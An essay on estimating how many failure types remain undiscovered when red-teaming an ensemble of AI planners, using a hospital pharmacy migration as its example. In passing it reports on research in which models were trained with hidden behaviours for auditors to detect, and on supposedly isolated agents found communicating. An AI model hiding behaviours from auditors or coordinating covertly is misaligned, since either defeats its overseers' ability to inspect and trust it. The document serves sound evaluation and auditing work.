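*Capture–recapture* estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For failure categories, two teams search the same ensemble independently. Suppose the first finds 20 categories, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team rediscovered half of the first team's categories, so its own 15 are probably about half of the total:

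(20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five.

This method assumes that neither the ensemble nor the category list changes between the searches, that the teams don't share ideas, and that every category is equally easy to find. The first assumption means developers have to delay repairs. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software in which a review team leaves the vulnerabilities it finds unfixed to see whether the quality-assurance team finds them again.

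The assumption that all categories are equally easy to find is almost certainly false. Suppose there are 40 categories, 20 easy ones that each team finds with probability 0.7 and 20 hard ones that each team finds with probability 0.1. On average, each team finds 16, with 10 in common, so the formula gives 16 × 16 / 10, or about 26. That estimate is 14 too low, even though the teams worked independently. As in Eckhardt and Lee's argument about redundant programs, variation in difficulty is enough to make separate teams find the same failures.

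Similar teams make the error worse. If both use the same attacker model and the same instructions, they may find 13 categories in common instead of 10, and the estimate falls from 30 to 23, only one more than the 22 they found in total. Teams with deliberately different assignments can make the estimate too high. If one looks mainly at data and the other mainly at scheduling, and they find only three categories in common, the estimate would be 100.

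*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested these methods using professional software inspectors and requirements documents whose defects were already known. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough, and the underestimates could be substantial. For larger groups, the paper recommended a jackknife method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) reports that most later evaluations made the same recommendation. An estimate from two red teams is therefore only a rough minimum, and four or more varied teams would give a better estimate.

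Testers can also check a search against failures they already know. They could withhold ten known categories of joint failure from the attacker and count how many it rediscovers. If it finds six, it has probably found at most about 60% of the unknown categories, since known failures tend to be easier to find. Briand and colleagues cite the same objection to planting artificial defects in software, which are often much easier to find than natural ones.

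### How directed search distorts the estimates

Good–Turing and Chao's method both assume that each failure found is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. An attacker that learns from its scores breaks this assumption, because every success changes what it tries next. Software testers call the resulting error *adaptive bias*.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies fuzzers that use feedback in this way. The chance of discovering a particular error rises as the fuzzer collects inputs that come closer to it. Estimators designed for random testing, which are based on what has happened so far, therefore substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might have needed to continue for orders of magnitude longer.

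Corrections exist, but they aren't yet precise. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on fuzzers that use feedback. One was at least a hundred times too low on all eight programs. The other two were too high, usually by a factor of ten or more, though the one that accounted for linked elements came closest. Overestimating is the safer error, since it leads testers to continue for too long.

Adaptive bias can't explain all the underestimates. Liyanage and colleagues also sampled at random from the results of their week-long tests, which removed the effect of feedback and fixed the true total. Early estimates were still far off and became useful only when the sample was within about a factor of ten of the size needed to find everything. A search with many rare categories will have the same difficulty however its tasks are chosen.

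Under one proposed rule, an estimate has become reliable when the number of categories seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The running example, with 12 and 6, hasn't reached that point. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, point out that the supporting proof covers only the case where all categories are equally common. They plan to test the rule on programs with known totals, so the rule is still a hypothesis.

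A simpler approach is to separate searching from estimating. Once the attacker has finished learning, testers can freeze it, give it no further feedback, and have it write several hundred new tasks from the same instructions. The joint failures among those tasks are much closer to independent draws, so testers can use Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next joint failure found by the frozen attacker would be a new kind of failure.

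The counts must come from that full set of finds, not from a MAP-Elites archive. An archive keeps only one task per cell, so every category in a one-dimensional archive would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 100%. False finds also inflate the estimate. A task that the grader misread in an unusual way can look like the only example of a new category, and a dozen such tasks would produce the whole 6% in the example.

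### How finely to divide the categories

All these methods depend on what counts as one category, so the same finds from the same ensemble can give very different estimates. If the testers treat every combination of drug, ward and unit as separate, nearly all of the 200 finds will be unique and the Good–Turing estimate will approach 100%. If they use only "omitted step" and "wrong step", they will have seen both many times and the estimate will be zero.

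Finer categories also affect the capture–recapture estimate, usually by reducing the overlap between teams and so raising the estimated total. Two teams that both found "unit mismatches" have one category in common. If the testers instead record that one team found a mismatch in doses and the other a mismatch in laboratory results, the teams have none in common.

The best division depends on what developers will do with the result. The two mismatches belong in one category if a single repair would fix both, and in separate categories if a repair for doses would leave laboratory results unsafe. Testers should choose this rule before the search, and someone who doesn't know which team made each find should apply it. Giving the estimates at two levels of detail shows how much they depend on the choice. Totals of 42 and 45 are more believable than totals of 42 and 300.

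At every level, the estimates cover only failures that the search could produce and the grader could recognise. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this limit for security testing, where a Good–Turing estimate applies only to an attacker whose resources and tool efficiency are similar to the tester's or lower. Someone with a better attacker, or with experience of a different hospital, is sampling from a different set of failures, and the 200 finds can't show how large that set is.

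## Failure types nobody has thought of

Suppose nobody at the hospital remembers that the pharmacy's old database ends every course of antibiotics after seven days unless a doctor renews it. The new database lacks this feature. After the move, every dose is correct and the record counts match, but some patients keep receiving antibiotics for weeks. All five plans fail because none includes a step to find out what the old software did automatically. A sound plan was possible, since running both databases side by side on test patients would have revealed the difference.

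Software engineers know about this kind of failure, so it is only a stand-in for one that nobody has imagined. In this example, the testers' category list contains nothing like it.

### How a failure type escapes

The attacker may never write a task that triggers the failure. If its tasks vary the contents of the databases but always describe software that only stores records, a larger budget won't help.

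A ready-made list of scenarios can make investigators more likely to miss failures that aren't on it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator look for them. In some runs, the investigator could read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool whose default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. When it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used the questions to follow up ideas from Petri. With Petri available, the investigator more often identified models that deferred to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but less often identified models that withheld information to protect animals (37, compared with 60).

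Even if a task triggers the failure, the grader may pass the plans. A pharmacy grader that compares each dose before and after the move will find no differences, so the task scores zero and the attacker abandons it. Extra graders may miss the failure too. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three language models marked about 1,000 short answers. At least one model was wrong on 244 of them. The models disagreed on 155 of these, which could have alerted a human reviewer, but all three made the same error on the other 89.

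Finally, the grader may notice the harm, but someone may file it under a familiar heading. A pharmacist who sees three weeks of antibiotics might record "date not copied", and the developers would add a check on end dates. The hospital would still lack everything else the old software did automatically, such as blocking two drugs that interact. Sheshadri and colleagues saw a similar mistake with a model trained to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries explicitly described the rising enthusiasm, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

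A more inventive attacker helps only with failures that no task has triggered. For failures filed in the wrong category, testers can use the correction test described earlier. If copying the end dates correctly doesn't repair a plan, its failure probably belongs in another category.

### Why estimates of unseen categories leave these out

The Good–Turing and capture–recapture estimates cover only failures that the search can produce and the grader can recognise. In the example of 200 finds, the estimated chance of a new category is therefore 6% however many failure types the search cannot reach.

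Misfiling a new failure type under a known one lowers the estimate, so overlooking a new type would make the testers more confident. If three of the finds labelled as unit mismatches were really three new types, each seen once, correct labels would raise the estimate from 6% to 7.5%.

### When every proposer makes the same mistake

One planner's confidence does not independently confirm its plan, but agreement among five is often evidence that the plan is sound. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), 34 models answered 169 radiology questions. When the most common answer was right, typically 88% of the models had chosen it, compared with 56% when it was wrong. When the models could look up information, the figures were 97% and 59%, but strong agreement still did not guarantee a correct answer.

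Disagreement between models can help testers decide which cases to check, but it cannot reveal an error that moves every model in the same direction. *Wrong Together* (2026) examined models that simulate human users. When these models were used to make comparisons, they disagreed more on an invalid estimate than on a valid one 87% of the time, but 58% of the variance in their errors was shared.

Disagreement can even mislead testers about which model is wrong. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) analyses the practice of judging classifiers by how often they depart from the majority. If the majority is wrong on 5% of cases, a classifier that makes exactly the same mistakes never departs from it, while a perfect classifier departs 5% of the time and looks worse. Similarly, testers who drop the grader that most often disagrees with the others may lose the only one that recognises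 an unfamiliar failure.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) derives when agreement is enough to establish that an answer is right. If a model's wrong answers always spread evenly over at least two alternatives, no wrong answer can receive more than half of the total, so any answer above 50% must be correct. But no level of agreement is enough if the wrong answers are all the same.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives the corresponding result for several models. The *shared-error floor* is the rate at which all of them give the same wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect. If each model that errs chooses one popular wrong answer with probability s, then for M models

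shared-error floor = (rate at which all M models are wrong) × sᴹ

The rate in brackets is β. For five proposers with a β of 1%, the floor is about 0.6% if s is 0.9 and 0.03% if s is 0.5. One ensemble can therefore fail without any disagreement almost 20 times as often as another with the same joint failure rate.

Liu measured a floor of 14.3% on a test with ten options per question, 3.0% on graduate-level science questions and almost zero on some competition mathematics. On a set of olympiad problems, the floor was 4.0%, but the formula had predicted 2.2%. Liu estimates the first factor from the average pairwise correlation, but Chen showed that this correlation cannot determine β for three or more models. Faulty reference answers could also have raised the measured floors.

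Asking each model again may not expose a shared mistake either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same wrong answer to a science question, both tended to be highly confident in it. This test was exploratory and included only 12 such questions, some of which may have been faulty.

When every plan leaves out the same step, the mistake is even harder to notice, because the evaluator has no text about that step to read. The pharmacy plans could also get a high disagreement score from differences in schedule and software that have nothing to do with antibiotics. If experts review only the cases with the most disagreement, testers should add a random sample of the rest.

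### Whether any search can limit unconceived failures

A sceptic might claim that no search can put a limit on failures nobody has conceived. The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a related argument about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp*. It concerns *eliminative inference*, defined as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors (Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*). This can go wrong if the true explanation was never considered. For example, physicists who rejected every known rival to Newton's theory of gravity had not considered Einstein's.

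Stanford argues that scientists throughout history have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported about as well as the ones they accepted. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position with their most fundamental theories.

A red team that tests an ensemble for 30 kinds of failure, finds none, and declares the ensemble sound is assuming that those 30 include every serious kind. The search itself provides little evidence for that assumption.

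But Stanford accepts that elimination works well in ordinary life, where people usually know the relevant possibilities. Some of his critics argue that scientists can justifiably trust parts of a theory without trusting all of it. A routine database move is closer to the ordinary case, because hospitals have carried out many and recorded what went wrong. The sceptic's argument is much stronger for a plan unlike anything people have tried. How far to trust a category list therefore depends partly on how well similar lists have anticipated failures in the same field.

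The claim is also too strong. A random sample of real tasks can include failures nobody has thought of. The upper limit of about 1% on β after 300 random tasks without a joint failure therefore covers those failures too, provided the grader would recognise them. But we can learn little about rare failures from a sample of that size.

Another reply is that people do find new types of failure when they search without a fixed list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red teams can do open-ended searches for new risks and adapt their tests to the system. This matters because AI models routinely fail in ways that people did not predict (*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, 2025). *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that every one revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have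 missed.

These discoveries show that search can find new failure types, so a sceptic who claims otherwise is wrong. They don't show how many remain to be found, and each one is also evidence that the previous list was incomplete.

Open exploration has to go beyond preset categories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety framework 7% for its approach to identifying unknown risks. The framework described looking for speculative problems, but only within predetermined kinds of output. By this standard, filling every cell of a MAP-Elites grid wouldn't count as open exploration, because the grid's categories are also preset. Testers could reserve part of their budget for people who have never seen the category list, such as a nurse who works nights and uses the pharmacy system differently from its managers.

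### The "security theater" criticism

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argue in their review that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to *security theater*, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

The six exercises covered models up to GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each found problematic behaviour, but none stopped the model's release, and only half produced public examples of the findings. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to provoke. Developers often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether the problems had gone away. The review also covered 104 research papers, which used the term "red-teaming" for very different activities.

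Releasing a model after red-teaming isn't in itself evidence that the red-teaming was theater, because the developers may have fixed the problems. The lack of detail about repairs is stronger evidence of that. The review also relied on public information about models that are now several generations old, so current private practice could be better or worse.

The criticism applies to a search for joint failure. If 10,000 tests turn up no task that defeats all five planners, that is weak evidence that no such task exists if the attacker wrote 9,000 variations on one idea, or if the grader passed every plan that lacked a unit check.

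*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that teams should aim to find what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could cause failure in real use, rather than collect clever ways of breaking a system. This includes the organisation's incentives and working practices, so teams would consider causes that no prompt can test, such as a hospital rewarding managers for finishing a move early. The exercise also becomes harder to judge, because such a broad question has no obvious stopping point.

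Another answer is to involve outsiders. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) supports public red-teaming but says that few people have tried to run large programmes. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues point out that external teams often have no power to block a release, though internal teams may have a conflict of interest over blocking one.

Their remedy is fuller reporting, including the resources used, the criteria for success, the repairs, and any important areas the team knowingly left untested. For an ensemble of planners, the organisation should also decide before the search which results would stop deployment, because a search whose results could not stop deployment serves mainly to reassure.

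### Testing a team's ability to find the unfamiliar

Testers can check whether they find failures that someone else knows about but has deliberately not told them about. This is a substitute for measuring how well they find failures nobody has thought of, which they cannot do directly.

One way to test whether red-teaming can find new failure types is to extend the earlier test, in which testers withhold ten known categories from the attacker. Testers would also remove those categories from the grader's checklist and the category list. Suppose the attacker triggers eight, the grader flags five of those, and people recognise three of the five as something new. The overall result is 3 out of 10, with two categories missed by the attacker, three by the grader and two by people. With only ten categories, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

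A low score is a clear warning, but a high score is only mildly reassuring because people had already thought of every hidden category. A language model may also have read about those categories during training, and testers cannot remove that knowledge by editing a list.

Something similar has happened in hazard analysis. The *STPA Handbook* describes comparisons between System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which works back from unacceptable outcomes to their causes, and older methods such as HAZOP. In some of these comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. This is encouraging, but the handbook exists to promote STPA.

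Alternatively, outsiders can plant a fault and challenge the team to find it. *AuditBench* is a large test of this kind, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

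The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. In one group, the investigator identified a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary conversation, but in 15 of 16 with the help of varied prompts. A team that finds nothing with one method may succeed with another.

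Outsiders could adapt this to joint failure by training the same omission into every proposer or planting it in a manual that all of them read. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would measure detection of designed faults, and natural ones may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour instilled by narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops more diffusely.

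Testers can also freeze their category list and replay incidents that become public later. For each incident, they ask whether the list would have led someone to write a test that exposed the failure. For example, the AI evaluation organisation METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated, so anyone relying on their independence would have been wrong.

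Checking an old list of failure types against later incidents uses real surprises, but hindsight makes it too easy to count an incident as covered. Almost any incident fits a category called "false assumption". A stricter version would have people who haven't heard of the incident write tasks from the old list, then check whether any of those tasks reproduces the failure. The attacker model must also predate the incident, because otherwise its training data may include it.

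Nobody seems to have published a replay against a fixed category list. The closest study is *How good are slop vestigators*, which removed the original analysis from the published record of an incident and asked AI agents to reconstruct the findings from the logs. The best models recovered up to 51% of the findings, and more time and greater capability both helped. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the incident came from a company's internal deployment, even when altered data pointed to Anthropic. Investigators built on one developer's models might therefore share a blind spot. But these investigators had logs of an incident that had already happened, and foreseeing an incident is presumably harder than explaining it afterwards.

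The remaining approach is to score a plan by its effects instead of checking it against a list of known errors. Testers could run copies of both pharmacy databases for a simulated month and check that every patient receives what the doctor intended each day. The antibiotic failure would appear on day eight, even though no category describes it. The copies need to run the real software, because a simulator written from the documentation would also lack the forgotten feature.

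There is little direct evidence for this approach with AI plans, and the nearest support again comes from STPA. In *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (2021), Thomas, Birla and colleagues describe introducing the method to 59 staff at the US nuclear regulator. Participants used it to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Teikari, in a 2014 review for the Finnish research institute VTT, reports that analysts using STPA have found faults in some systems that older methods had missed. However, the sessions at the regulator were exploratory training rather than a controlled comparison, and a new team might find extra flaws with any method.

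Scoring consequences reduces the need to anticipate causes, but someone still has to decide which consequences to measure. A simulation that tracks only drugs and doses would miss a failure in which the new screens are so slow that nurses stop checking patients' allergies.

### Safeguards that need no list of failures

Some precautions limit harm even when nobody foresaw its cause. The simplest is to make each step reversible. The pharmacy could keep its old database complete and up to date for a month after the move. All five plans already include a procedure for rolling back to the old database, but these procedures may also share a mistake. If doctors enter new prescriptions only in the new database, rolling back would lose them. Someone outside the ensemble should therefore design and test the rollback. A rollback also can't undo a dose a patient has already received, so this safeguard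 is weakest where mistakes cause immediate and permanent harm.

Drexler's open agency model already has agents carry out plans in small, monitored steps. In a hospital with 600 patients, the pharmacy could start with one ward of 30, exposing only 5% of patients at first. A three-day trial would miss any failure that appears only after the seventh day of a course of antibiotics. A small trial can also miss rare failures. If a failure affects 1 patient in 500, there is a 94% chance that a ward of 30 will show no sign of it. The hospital can reduce this risk by expanding gradually and continuing to compare patients' treatment with what their doctors intended.

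Incident reporting helps an organisation learn from failures it didn't catch. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. An organisation that uses several planners should keep the rejected plans as well as the one it carried out. If one of the rejected plans would have stopped the antibiotics on time, the evaluator chose badly. If none would have, all the planners failed together, and the testers have a new category of failure to search.
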